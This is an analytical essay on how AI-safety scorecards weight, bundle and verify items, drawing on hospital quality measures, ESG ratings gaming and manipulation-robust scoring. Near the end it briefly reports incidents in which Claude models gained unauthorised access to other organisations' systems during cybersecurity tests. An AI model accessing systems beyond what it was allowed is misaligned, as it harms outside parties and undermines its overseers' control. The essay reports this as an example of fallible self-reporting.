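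Written standards also leave room for judgement. Anthropic earned the point for researcher credits partly because it reviews applications on the first Monday of each month. OpenAI, which missed the point, reviews applications to its main programme every three months, yet the scorer found no policy on timing. OpenAI would have missed the point anyway because it lacked selection criteria, but a company reading the two reports could reasonably wonder how quickly it has to decide on applications.

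Anthropic objected to the item on basic model properties and asked the researchers to either award it the point or split the item by property. Splitting the item would give the company partial credit for the properties it was willing to publish, and the researchers would have less leverage over the ones it considers trade secrets. That leverage may be small, since Anthropic accepted a zero rather than disclose its model's size.

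Companies do publish some things that earn no points. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items in 2024, which raised their scores by 14.2 points. About one in seven of the new disclosures earned nothing. Several companies gave general information about their instructions to data workers or assurances that pay exceeded the local minimum wage. They may have thought the information worth publishing for its own sake or misjudged what would earn a point.

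### The case for bundles in hospitals

Thomas Nolan and Donald Berwick, two specialists in improving health care, argued for all-or-nothing scoring in a 2006 article in the medical journal *JAMA*. Hospitals usually reported a separate figure for each treatment, such as the share of heart-attack patients who received aspirin. Nolan and Berwick proposed reporting the share of patients who received every treatment they needed. According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Author in the Room* (2018), one of their main points was that this measure is closer to what patients want. A hospital's high average is little help to a patient who needs five treatments and receives only four.

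*All-or-None Measurement of Health Care Quality* (2006), a reply to letters about the article, gives another reason for bundling measures. Bundling makes flaws in a hospital's systems easier to see and shifts more responsibility from individual doctors and nurses to the organisation. Telling staff to try harder was not the answer, according to the reply.

All-or-nothing scoring makes flaws more visible than averaging does. Suppose each patient needs five steps of care, and staff complete each step 90% of the time, independently of the others. The average score is 90%, but the all-or-nothing score is only $0.9^5$, or 59%, because it counts only patients who receive all five steps. If staff raise each step to 95%, the average rises by 5 percentage points and the all-or-nothing score by 18.

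The same arithmetic magnifies scoring errors. If an assessor wrongly rejects 5% of good answers, a company that meets all ten items in a bundle will fail it 40% of the time. If the items counted separately, the company would lose only half a point out of ten on average.

All-or-nothing scores also hide differences among poor performers. A doctor who misses one step for every patient scores zero, the same as a doctor who misses every step. Weng, Hess and Lipner (2011) used doctors' records of diabetes care to compare all-or-nothing scoring with a weighted average. They call the weighted average "compensatory" because good care on one measure can make up for poor care on another, and they note that it lets researchers identify the worst performers.

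### The sepsis bundle

In October 2015, Medicare began requiring hospitals to report how often they met SEP-1, an all-or-nothing bundle of steps for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within three hours of the onset of severe sepsis, staff must take blood cultures, give antibiotics that act against many kinds of bacteria and measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. If the lactate level is high, they must test it again within six hours of onset. Patients with dangerously low blood pressure or very high lactate also need a large volume of fluid, and some need drugs to raise their blood pressure. A case counts as a failure if staff miss any required step, even if they miss only the repeat lactate test.

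The main evidence in favour is a 2022 study of Medicare patients at more than 3,000 hospitals, published in the journal *Chest* by Sean Townsend and colleagues. They matched patients who received the full bundle with similar patients who didn't. Among those who received it, 21.8% died within 30 days, compared with 27.5% of the others. But staff find it easier to complete every step on time when a patient's symptoms are clear, and medical records don't fully capture how confusing a case was. Some of the difference may therefore come from the patients rather than the bundle.

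In a 2021 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Chanu Rhee and colleagues examined what happened at 114 hospitals when SEP-1 began. The share of patients with suspected sepsis who had a lactate test rose from 55% in late 2013 to 77% in late 2017, but the measure's introduction brought no significant change in deaths. Ian Barbash and colleagues reported similar results the same year from 11 hospitals in one health system. Lactate testing rose much more than the use of antibiotics or fluids, and deaths did not clearly change.

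Townsend and colleagues asked whether patients who received the whole bundle did better, while the other two teams asked whether patients did better once hospitals had to report it. Both results could be right if the full bundle helps but the measure led few additional hospitals to complete it. The large rise in lactate testing fits that explanation. A blood test is one of the cheapest steps, and hospitals improved on it even though it earned them no credit without the rest of the bundle. The incentive was also weak, because Medicare's payments at first depended only on reporting the results, and didn't depend on the results themselves until the 2026 fiscal year.

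Critics also worry that SEP-1 encourages doctors to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics. Early sepsis can look like other illnesses, and a doctor who waits for more evidence risks failing the whole bundle, but the measure doesn't penalise unnecessary treatment. In 2021 the Infectious Diseases Society of America recommended limiting the bundle to septic shock, the most severe form, in which delay is most dangerous. Rhee and colleagues found that broad-spectrum antibiotic use was already rising before SEP-1 and did not rise faster when the measure began. This weakens the claim that SEP-1 caused the rise, but it doesn't show how many prescriptions were necessary.

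An all-or-nothing item that includes a deadline could discourage useful safety tests. If a company lost credit for its tests unless it published a full safety report on the day it released a model, it might leave out an experiment that was informative but slow.

### A limit on hospital stars

Medicare's overall hospital star rating is mostly an average. Deaths, safety, readmissions and patients' experiences each count for 22%, and timely and effective care counts for 12%. So a hospital with many infections could earn five stars if it did well on everything else.

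A rule that Medicare finalised in November 2025 limits the star ratings of hospitals that perform poorly on safety. In the 2026 ratings, hospitals in the lowest-scoring 25% for safety can receive no more than four stars. From 2027, Medicare will instead deduct one star from every hospital in that group that has more than one. Hospitals with results on fewer than three safety measures are exempt from both the cap and the deduction.

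The cap affects only the few hospitals that would otherwise have five stars. The deduction gives hospitals at almost every level a reason to leave the worst quarter, but it also means that a small difference in safety results can decide whether they lose rating, and the threshold moves with other hospitals' results. The limit is too new for studies to show whether hospitals have become safer in response.

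### What an average allows

The AI Safety Index averages its domain grades with no cap or minimum, so a company can make up for a poor grade in one domain with a good grade in another. In the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute's experts gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. One reviewer described Anthropic's plan for reducing existential risk as "sensible but entirely inadequate". The two grades average 2.3, the same as a C+ in both domains.

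A publisher who finds this too generous could use the lowest domain grade as the overall grade. A geometric mean is a compromise. It multiplies the six domain scores and takes the sixth root:

$$G = (d_1 \times d_2 \times d_3 \times d_4 \times d_5 \times d_6)^{1/6}$$

A low score pulls down a geometric mean more than it does an ordinary average. The United Nations adopted the geometric mean for its Human Development Index in 2010 so that a country's high income would no longer fully make up for poor health or schooling.

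The table applies all three methods to the Index's domain grades.

| Company | Average | Lowest domain | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 1.3 (D+) | 2.45 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 1.3 (D+) | 2.05 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.0 (D) | 1.87 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0 (F) | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0 (F) | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0 (F) | 0 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0 (F) | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0 (F) | 0 |
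| Mistral | 0.12 | 0 (F) | 0 |

The averages are 0.06 to 0.31 lower than the institute's published scores. They are calculated from the domain letter grades, which the institute appears to round down, as it does the overall grades. This rounding puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai in the averages, although Z.ai leads by 0.01 in the published scores.

All three leaders score lowest on existential safety, and the other six companies fail it. With a minimum rule, no company would score above a D+, and Meta would get the same grade as Mistral despite doing better in every other domain. The geometric mean barely changes the leaders' scores, because their grades are fairly even across domains. It mainly affects companies with an F, because an F counts as zero and a single zero makes the overall score zero.

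The three methods differ more in which further improvements they reward. Suppose Anthropic could raise its grade by a full point in either existential safety or information sharing.

| Improvement | Average | Lowest domain | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential safety, D+ to C+ | +0.17 | +1.0 | +0.24 |
| Information sharing, B+ to A+ | +0.17 | 0 | +0.11 |

With an average, the two improvements raise the overall score equally, so a company that cares about its grade will choose the easier one. That is likely to be information sharing, where the items include publishing the instructions companies give their chatbots and answering the institute's survey. With a geometric mean, the improvement in existential safety raises the score more than twice as much as the one in information sharing, and with a minimum rule, it is the only one that raises the score.

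An average is too generous if strength in one kind of safety work can't make up for weakness in another. Publishing incident reports won't stop a model that its developers can't control, which is an argument for a minimum score in each domain. But good whistleblower protection might expose a weakness in a company's safety tests, so the domains are not entirely separate.

### When the weakest grade decides

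A minimum rule makes the overall grade depend heavily on errors in a single domain. Suppose a company deserves exactly 2.0 in all six domains, and each domain's score is independently equally likely to come out 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low. In an average, the errors tend to cancel. The minimum will be 1.7 unless all six errors are in the company's favour, which has a 1 in 64 chance of happening. A company with uneven grades would suffer less from this, since errors in its better domains wouldn't matter, but any error in its worst domain would change the overall grade by the same amount.

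The Index is vulnerable to this because not every expert grades every domain. If five experts grade existential safety and one of them lowers a company's grade by 0.3, the company's score in that domain falls by 0.06. Its average across domains falls by 0.01, while its minimum falls by 0.06. Existential safety is also hard to grade because the experts have to judge plans for systems that don't exist yet.

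A geometric mean is most sensitive to scores close to zero. If Meta's score for existential safety were 0.1 instead of 0, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 0.80. Raising that score from 0.1 to 0.5 would add only another 0.25. The published F may well hide a difference of this size, since every score below 0.7 becomes an F. A publisher using a geometric mean would need to work from the unrounded scores and give the lowest grade a value above zero.

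Companies that are far behind might also stop trying. Mistral failed five of the six domains. It would gain about 0.12 under an average by raising any one of them from 0 to a D−, but under a minimum rule it would gain nothing until it had raised all five. Like the example company at 0.25, it might decide that the grade wasn't worth the effort. Meta failed only existential safety, so a minimum rule would give it a strong reason to work on that domain and no reason to improve in the others.

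A cap near the top of the scale avoids much of this discouragement. For example, the institute could keep its average but give no company more than a C unless it had at least a C− in existential safety. In Summer 2026, only Anthropic's grade would have fallen, from a C+ to a C, and it could have recovered the C+ by improving its existential safety grade by one step. OpenAI would also have needed to improve in that domain to reach a C+. Mistral would still have gained from progress in any domain.

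## How weights direct effort

Instead of making an audit compulsory, a publisher can make it worth more points than the other items. An item's weight sets how much of the grade a company gets for doing the work. The weights add up to a fixed total, so a publisher who raises one has to lower another.

### Moving points between items

When all four items were worth 10 points and the example company would put in up to 0.3 units of effort per point, it wrote its two documents and skipped the trial and the audit. Suppose the publisher moves the 10 points for clearer framework wording to the audit. The audit now earns 20 points, for which the company would put in up to 6 units of effort. It takes only 5, so the company commissions it. The company still writes the whistleblowing policy but leaves the framework as it is. The safety value rises from 1.5 to 9, although the company cares no more about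 its grade than before.

The table adds two more systematic ways to divide the 40 points, with the resulting safety value in brackets.

| Points for policy, wording, trial and audit | A point is worth 0.3 | A point is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal: 10, 10, 10, 10 | Both documents (1.5) | Both documents (1.5) |
| Moved to the audit: 10, 0, 10, 20 | Policy and audit (9) | Policy (1) |
| In proportion to safety value: 2.6, 1.3, 15.5, 20.6 | Trial and audit (14) | Nothing (0) |
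| In proportion to cost: 3.6, 3.6, 14.5, 18.2 | All four items (15.5) | Nothing (0) |

Weighting by cost does best at 0.3 because every item is then worth slightly more to the company than it costs, but this method would reward expensive, useless work just as much. Weighting by safety value avoids that problem, but the company then skips two cheap documents that would have done some good. At 0.2, both methods do worse than equal weights because the company can't justify the trial or the audit at any of these weights, and the publisher has removed the company's reason to write the documents. Heavy weights on difficult work therefore suit a scorecard that companies already care about.

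### Equal weights with unequal influence

The weight determines what a given improvement earns, but an item's influence on the ranking also depends on how much companies' scores on it vary. If every company gets the same score on an item, the item can't separate them, however heavy its weight. For a scorecard that adds up weighted dimensions, the share of the variation in overall scores that comes from dimension $d$ is

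$$\frac{w_d\,\mathrm{cov}(s_d, S)}{\mathrm{var}(S)}$$

where $w_d$ is the dimension's weight, $s_d$ is a company's score on it and $S$ is the overall score. The covariance measures how closely the two scores rise and fall together across companies, and the variance measures how widely the overall scores are spread.

SaferAI gives its four dimensions equal weight, but the scores that Stelling and colleagues published range from 7% to 49% on risk governance and only from 5% to 28% on risk analysis and evaluation. With equal weights, governance accounts for 32% of the variation in overall scores across their twelve companies, risk treatment for 31%, risk identification for 20% and risk analysis for 17%. Governance therefore influences the ranking nearly twice as much as risk analysis does.

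Companies can raise their scores more by copying competitors on governance than on risk analysis. A company with the median score in every dimension would gain about 14 percentage points overall if it matched the best existing framework on every governance item. Doing the same for risk analysis would add about 3 points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risks don't exist yet.

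An item that every company does badly on can still offer a large reward. No company scored above 10% on looking for unknown kinds of risk, so that item hardly affects the ranking today. The first company to do it well would earn most of the item's weight and gain on all its competitors.

### What companies did when Sustainalytics changed its weights

The ESG rater Sustainalytics used to update its ratings every month and often changed the weights of its items. In *ESG Ratings Management*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024) used these changes to test whether companies follow the weights. They studied 300 companies from August 2009 to September 2019. Sustainalytics used 163 items over that period, and about 60 of them applied to a typical company in any month.

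When an item's weight rose by one percentage point, companies' raw scores on that item rose in the same month by 0.9 points out of 100, or about 14% of a typical change in score. Most increases in weight were smaller than one percentage point. The average increase was 0.44 percentage points, and the average raw score rose with it from 46.2 to 47.2. That is equivalent to about one company in every hundred going from 0 to 100, which were the most common raw scores.

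Cornaggia and Cornaggia controlled for each company's usual score on the item, its general performance that month and the trend in the item across all companies, so a company improving on everything, or a sudden fashion for one issue, would not produce the result. The effect was strongest for environmental items and not statistically significant for governance. It was positive in ten of the eleven calendar years, but significant in only five.

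Scores did not fall when weights fell. This would make sense if companies had responded by writing policies, which take effort to produce but almost none to keep in place.

The speed of the response is suspicious, because a company can't change much in its factories in a month. Cornaggia and Cornaggia first checked for real improvements using RepRisk, a service that records news reports of environmental, social and governance incidents. They split each raw score into the part that the weights could predict and the remainder. A higher predicted score did not lead to fewer incidents over the next 12 months, even when they counted severe incidents more heavily.

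They then examined the public register of toxic emissions that the KLD studies had used. They found little evidence that companies released, recycled or treated different amounts of toxic chemicals over the following two years. Among items meant to measure performance, a higher predicted score was associated with less off-site treatment and transfer two years later, but the differences were negligible, at 0.003 and 0.005 standard deviations.

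These tests might miss a real improvement at a few companies. The predicted score depends only on the item's weight, so it is the same for a company that responded and one that ignored the change. A policy against money laundering may also take more than a year to prevent a scandal. The speed of the response is better evidence that the changes were cosmetic than the lack of later benefits is.

Cornaggia and Cornaggia also considered whether Sustainalytics, rather than the companies, had produced the pattern by redefining items when it changed their weights. Scores did become more volatile when weights rose, which fits this explanation, but redefining an item should be as likely to lower scores as to raise them. Sustainalytics could still have produced the pattern if its analysts searched harder for evidence on items that had become important. They could have found policies that companies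 already had, which would have raised scores without any response from the companies.

Sustainalytics does not seem to have favoured items on which companies did well. The items it dropped had an average score of 61.5 in their last month, while new items started at 47.6.

Cornaggia and Cornaggia favour "ratings management" as the explanation. Sustainalytics sent each company a draft report and asked for comments before publishing the rating, so a company could point to a policy the analysts had missed or quickly write one. The effect was largest for preparedness items, such as having a human rights policy, and smaller for disclosure and for performance items such as staff turnover. It was also generally larger at companies with more ESG funds among their shareholders or more sales in Europe, where customers and investors pay more attention to these issues. Cornaggia and Cornaggia concede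 that the pattern among shareholders is "not stark".

These figures come from the June 2024 version. *Jess Cornaggia CV* (2026) lists a newer version of the study, which remains a working paper.

*Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (2024) reports a similar response after another rater, Refinitiv, revised its scoring in 2020. Companies that lost points in the revision later improved their scores through disclosure and internal processes, although this trend may have started before the revision.

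New weights can also change a company's grade when the company does nothing. Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite a *Bloomberg Businessweek* investigation of 155 MSCI upgrades, which found that up to half the companies were upgraded only because of changes in method, such as new weights. A publisher could show which grade changes came from new weights by using them to recalculate the previous edition's scores.

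### Less weight for items that are easy to fake

If companies respond to a heavier weight on policies by writing one in a few days, the publisher has a reason to reduce that weight. Economists have worked out that the size of the reduction should depend on how much companies differ in their ability to game the item. If all of them could exaggerate by the same amount, their scores would rise together and the ranking would stay as accurate as before, but the effort would be wasted.

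Suppose one company deserves 60 on an item and another deserves 70. The first has a large policy team and exaggerates its score by 20 points, while the second manages only 5. Their scores are now 80 and 75, so the worse company leads. In the standard model, companies exaggerate in proportion to the item's weight. If the publisher halves the weight, the scores become 70 and 72.5, and the better company leads again.

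Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik call this problem "muddled" information, because a high score could mean either a good record or a talent for gaming. Reducing the weight makes the score less muddled but also discards some of what the item reveals about real differences. In a simple version with one item, the most accurate weight $\beta$ satisfies

$$(b-\beta)\,\sigma_x^2 = 2\beta^3\sigma_g^2$$

Here $b$ is the best weight if nobody games the item, $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance in companies' true performance and $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance in how easily they can exaggerate it. If all three equal 1, the best weight is about 0.59. A publisher who kept adjusting the weight to fit the latest gamed scores would settle at about 0.68, which is too high because it treats the gaming as fixed when the weight itself encourages it. Frankel and Kartik therefore advise committing to a lower weight than the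 data seem to justify.

Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* extends the analysis to several items. The most accurate score gives less weight to some items to discourage distortion, and more weight to others so that the score stays correct on average.

These models are about accuracy, and they treat every response to the score as a distortion. But a company that runs a real uplift trial because the item has a heavy weight is doing what the publisher wants. If a scorecard aims to change behaviour, its publisher has a reason to reduce an item's weight when the item is easy to fake, but not when it is easy to genuinely improve on.

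Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested the idea in Kenya, where lenders use people's phone records to decide how much to lend them. Borrowers have learned which habits raise their limits. The researchers built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them based on that use. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports 1,557 participants.

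The researchers first measured how easily people could change each habit by randomly offering participants money for things such as making more calls in a week. People found it easier to change outgoing calls and texts than incoming ones, and easier to change texts than calls, which cost more. They found it harder to change how much their call lengths varied than to change the average length. People who described themselves as good with technology found the habits easier to change, and differences of this kind make a score less accurate.

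The researchers then built rules that guessed personal traits from phone use. One set used a standard statistical method, which assumes that people won't change their behaviour. The other allowed for manipulation and gave less weight to habits that were easy to change. Participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if, for example, the app guessed that they had a high income. Some also learned the details of the rule. Revealing those details made the standard rules perform 23% worse and the manipulation-robust rules 9.3% worse, though these estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points.

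The publisher of an AI scorecard can't copy this method directly, because it covers too few companies to run experiments and has no independent measure of their safety. It can still ask how quickly a company with no interest in safety could satisfy each item. The Sustainalytics results suggest starting with items that a company can satisfy just by having a policy.

Correcting a scorecard's weights only after companies game them may work badly. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this approach in an example they chose to show how it can fail. When the rule-maker used only the latest round of data, the weights swung between heavy and light. When it used all past data, the weights took more than a thousand rounds to get close to stable values. The AI Safety Index has two editions a year, so it would have far fewer rounds in which to correct its weights.

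### Published, hidden and discretionary weights

SaferAI publishes the weight of every item, which its researchers set according to how important they think the item is for managing risk. A company can therefore calculate how many points each change to its framework would add, and begin with the changes that add the most for the least effort. This is an advantage if the weights match the items' actual importance for managing risk.

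Hiding the weights makes that calculation harder. The Kenyan experiment suggests that a publisher gains a lot by hiding them if the rule is easy to manipulate, and less if it is robust. But a secret rule may not stay secret, and Björkegren and colleagues warn that the damage can then come unexpectedly. Secrecy also prevents well-intentioned companies from learning what the publisher considers important.

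The Future of Life Institute leaves the weights inside each domain to its expert reviewers, so even the institute doesn't know in advance how much an item will count. Companies can still direct their effort according to the weights they expect. Suppose a company thinks an item is equally likely to count for 10% or 40% of a domain. If it cares about its average result and credit rises in a straight line, it will treat the item as counting for 25%, just as it would if the institute had published that weight.

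The reviewers' freedom to discount empty gestures is a stronger defence. For example, they thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality, but that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. Meta would have received full credit under a checklist that covered only the policy's text.

Because reviewers choose their own weights, companies get little guidance on what to do first. The institute advises OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling its internal Safety Advisory Group and to make the thresholds in its safety framework measurable, but OpenAI can't tell which change would raise its grade more. The institute could ask reviewers how much weight they gave each item and publish the averages after each edition. Companies would then have a rough list of priorities, and reviewers could still mark down a hollow policy. But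 companies might neglect the items with low averages.

How well discretion works depends on the people who use it. If the study that MIT Sloan described is right, MSCI's committees used their discretion to keep ratings stable, which has little to do with how well companies behave.

### Weights chosen by a statistical model

Medicare once used a statistical model to set the weights inside each group of measures in its hospital star ratings. The model assumed that all the results in a group, such as safety, reflected one underlying quality that nobody could observe directly. It gave the most weight to the measures that seemed to track that quality best, based on how scores on the measures moved together across hospitals.

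In 2018, Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned from a preview of Medicare's star ratings that it was about to fall from five stars to three. Its analysts traced the fall to the group of safety measures, where the rating model had shifted most of the weight from a composite measure of several complications to complications after hip and knee replacements. Medicare postponed the release of the ratings.

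A model of this kind can be unstable when a group contains two largely unrelated sets of measures. It has to treat one set as the sign of underlying quality, and a small change in the data can switch it to the other. A hospital planning a few years ahead therefore couldn't tell which kind of safety would count. Even stable weights would have reflected how closely the measures were related, rather than how much harm each complication did to patients.

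In 2021 Medicare replaced the model with a simple average of the measures in each group, and it sets the group weights itself. The new weights are cruder but easier to predict. They still vary a little between hospitals, because each measure counts for more at a hospital that reports fewer measures.

### Why raters disagree

Publishers argue over weights, but weights explain little of the disagreement between ESG ratings. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six prominent raters to find out why their ratings differed. According to Cornaggia and Cornaggia's summary of the results, 56% of the disagreement came from measurement (raters judged the same issue differently), 38% from scope (they covered different issues) and 6% from weights.

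According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Market for ESG Ratings*, ESG ratings differ in scope partly because they can cover matters as unrelated as biodiversity and product liability, and each rater has to choose where to focus its effort. A credit rating, by contrast, assesses a single risk.

Weights may still have a significant effect on companies, even though Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that they explain only a small share of the differences between existing ratings. A company deciding what to do next cares about how many points each step will earn, which depends on the weights.

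The scores of Meta and Google DeepMind illustrate how the three causes work in AI scorecards. SaferAI scored Meta one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind 15 points ahead. Google DeepMind did better on SaferAI's risk treatment dimension, by 27% to 20%, and would overtake Meta if SaferAI raised that dimension's weight from a quarter to slightly more than a third and divided the rest equally among the other three. But no weighting of the four dimensions could put Google DeepMind more than 7 points ahead. The rest of the gap between the two scorecards must come from differences within the dimensions or from AI Lab Watch's wider scope.

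Google DeepMind has a higher grade than Meta in all six domains of the AI Safety Index, so no set of domain weights could put Meta ahead. In the safety frameworks domain, where the Index uses SaferAI's list of items, the reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. The reviewers were reading newer documents, and Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use of its models, so part of this disagreement may reflect a real change.

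A company that faces two scorecards adds up what a step earns on both, and takes it when

$$v_1\,\Delta p_1 + v_2\,\Delta p_2 > c$$

where the subscripts stand for the two scorecards. Suppose a point on either is worth 0.3 to the example company and both give 10 points for an audit. The audit is worth 6 units and costs 5, so the company commissions it, which it would not do for one scorecard alone. If the second publisher judges the same audit more harshly and gives it 5 points, it is worth only 4.5 and the company skips it. The whistleblowing policy costs 1 and is worth writing even if only one scorecard counts it. Disagreement of this kind therefore discourages expensive work first.

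Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite a theoretical paper by Azarmsa and Shapiro that also concludes that disagreement among raters may reduce companies' efforts. They were therefore surprised that companies responded to Sustainalytics, since it was one of many raters. But the responses they found were mostly cheap, so a company might make them for a single rater.

Disagreement between raters can also make gaming less effective. A company that rewrites its framework to suit SaferAI's checklist will gain less from a scorecard that also counts test results and press reports. This protection weakens if companies can choose which raters to take seriously. *Rate the Raters 2025* (2025), a survey by the sustainability consultancy ERM, found that companies typically engaged with far fewer ESG ratings than before. *Corporate Management of Environmental, Social, and Governance Ratings and Rating Divergence*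 (2026), a study of 13 listed German companies, identifies "Selective Engagers" as one of four types of company, grouped by how they handle conflicting ratings.

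## What counts as proof

A company can earn the same ten points on a scorecard with an afternoon of writing or months of work, depending on what the assessor accepts as evidence. A published promise is the easiest evidence to supply. An assessor can instead ask for the company's own report of what it has done, a test by outsiders, or an audit by people with access to the company's internal records.

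Suppose the example company can earn 10 points for its human uplift trial under any of these standards, and looks for the way that takes the least effort.

| What the assessor accepts | Cheapest way to earn the points | Cost | Safety value | Worth doing if a point is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published promise | Promise to run a trial | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Company's own report | Run a small, easy trial and describe it well | 1.5 | 1 | 0.15 |
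| Outside test | Let outsiders run the full trial | 5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Audit with inside access | Run the full trial and open the records | 6 | 7 | 0.6 |

The full trial takes 4 units of effort, and the rest of the effort goes into giving outsiders access and answering their questions. The audit adds a little more safety because auditors may notice problems that don't appear in the trial's results.

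When an assessor stops accepting the company's own report and asks for an outside test, the company replaces the small trial with a full one if a point is worth 0.55 to it, but runs no trial at all if a point is worth only 0.3. A publisher who asks for better proof may therefore also have to give the item more weight.

Strict standards are easier to meet for companies that already do the work, while a promise takes the same effort whether or not the company means it. A company that has run the full trial for its own reasons needs only 1 more unit of effort to satisfy outside testers, or 2 to satisfy auditors, and would do either at 0.3.

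### Copying the best clauses

SaferAI's ratings depend entirely on published frameworks. To see how high a company could score with existing wording, Stelling and colleagues took the best score any company had achieved on each of the 65 items and combined them using SaferAI's weights. The result, which they call the "peer ceiling", is 51%. A company with the median score of 18% could nearly triple it by copying clauses from its competitors, without changing anything it does.

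The clauses are public, so a company could copy the one on board oversight from Naver and the one on a risk committee from G42, which each scored 90% on those items. It could also copy NVIDIA's clause on safety drills and Amazon's nearly three-page description of its security measures.

On 24 of the 65 items, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. They suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from the others, or that the others may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. However, 24 is fewer than chance would predict. Seven of the twelve companies are outside the leading five, and they would have led on about 38 items if every company had been equally likely to come top. G42's high scores may also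 owe something to SaferAI's help in writing its framework.

Stelling and colleagues accept that their method can underrate a company that does more than it writes down and overrate one that does less. They respond that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly. They also argue that if detailed promises expose a company to legal liability, that is the accountability a framework is supposed to provide. They found that model cards, the documents companies publish to describe a model and its test results, vary too much in depth to score consistently, even within one company.

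This defence works better for low scores than for high ones. A low score shows that a company has not publicly committed to a practice, which is a fair criticism whatever happens in private. But when a company scores highly for making a commitment, that doesn't show the company has kept it. For example, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised to share its evaluation results. xAI still scored 75% on SaferAI's item about reporting risks to the public.

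### When a broken promise can bring a fine

SaferAI gives more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". SB 53 pulls the other way, because a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and it can hardly break a promise that it "may" do something. A company that cares about both will choose the firmer wording if

$$v\,\Delta p > q\,F$$

where $v$ is now the value of a point in dollars, $\Delta p$ is the number of points the firmer wording adds, $q$ is the chance that the company breaks the promise and pays for it, and $F$ is the penalty.

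Raising an item of average weight from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points to a SaferAI score. If the company sees a 5% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected fine is $50,000, so the firmer wording is worthwhile only if a point is worth more than $125,000. That is a small sum for companies above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, for which even the maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Lawsuits and bad publicity after a violation could cost more than the fine.

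For a company that is sure to keep its promise, $q$ is close to zero, so firm wording adds little to the fines it expects to pay. The fines can therefore make firm promises more informative, because a company that expects to break such a promise also expects to pay more. But even a sincere company can't be certain what it will do with a model it hasn't built yet, and uncertainty over what counts as a violation gives its lawyers another reason to prefer "may".

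SB 53 also lets a company rewrite a promise before breaking it, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Companies have reasons other than fines to use vague wording. xAI changed several instances of "would" to "may" in August 2025, a month before the law was signed.

An assessor can reduce the conflict by giving credit for checks on what a company does. Stelling and colleagues already do this on some items, where a commitment to outside audits can make up for less definite promises. The company can then keep some flexibility, while an auditor finds out how the company uses it.

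### What companies report about themselves

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made the same eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models and protect them from theft. If an assessor had scored only the promises, all sixteen would have received the same mark. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored them on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct. OpenAI came first with 83%, Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, received the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

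Some of this spread may come from differences in what companies disclose rather than in what they do. The average score on the promise to protect model weights was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. It is unlikely that all eleven left their most valuable files unprotected. They may have said little because describing their defences could help an attacker.

The commitments were often so vague that it was unclear what a company had to do to keep them. The White House also set up no way to monitor whether companies were keeping them, a key design flaw according to the study.

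The Future of Life Institute asks companies whether they have implemented their safety frameworks. In the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that it had put most of the policies and safeguards in its framework fully into operation. The institute lists Meta's framework in the same category, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. A company's answer can earn credit with the reviewers, but the institute has no way to check it. SB 53 gives large developers some reason to answer accurately, because it prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

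Honest reports can also be wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

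According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that revealed a fourth incident. Staff found them in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. Preparing for an outside review therefore improved the company's own report before the reviewers reached any conclusion.

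### What silence earns

An assessor who finds no information about an item has to decide how to score it. The study of the White House commitments gave companies zero for protecting model weights if they said nothing about it. The Future of Life Institute left the subject out of its index, so companies lose no points there for saying nothing. The ESG rater Refinitiv used to give half marks for missing data.

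Giving half marks for silence encourages companies with poor records to disclose nothing. Suppose companies' true scores on an item are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If silence earns 50, every company below 50 does better by staying silent. The rater could instead give silent companies their average true score, which is 25. Those between 25 and 50 would then gain by disclosing, and the average of the rest would fall to 12.5. If the rater kept lowering the mark to match the new average, the mark would approach zero and almost every company would disclose.

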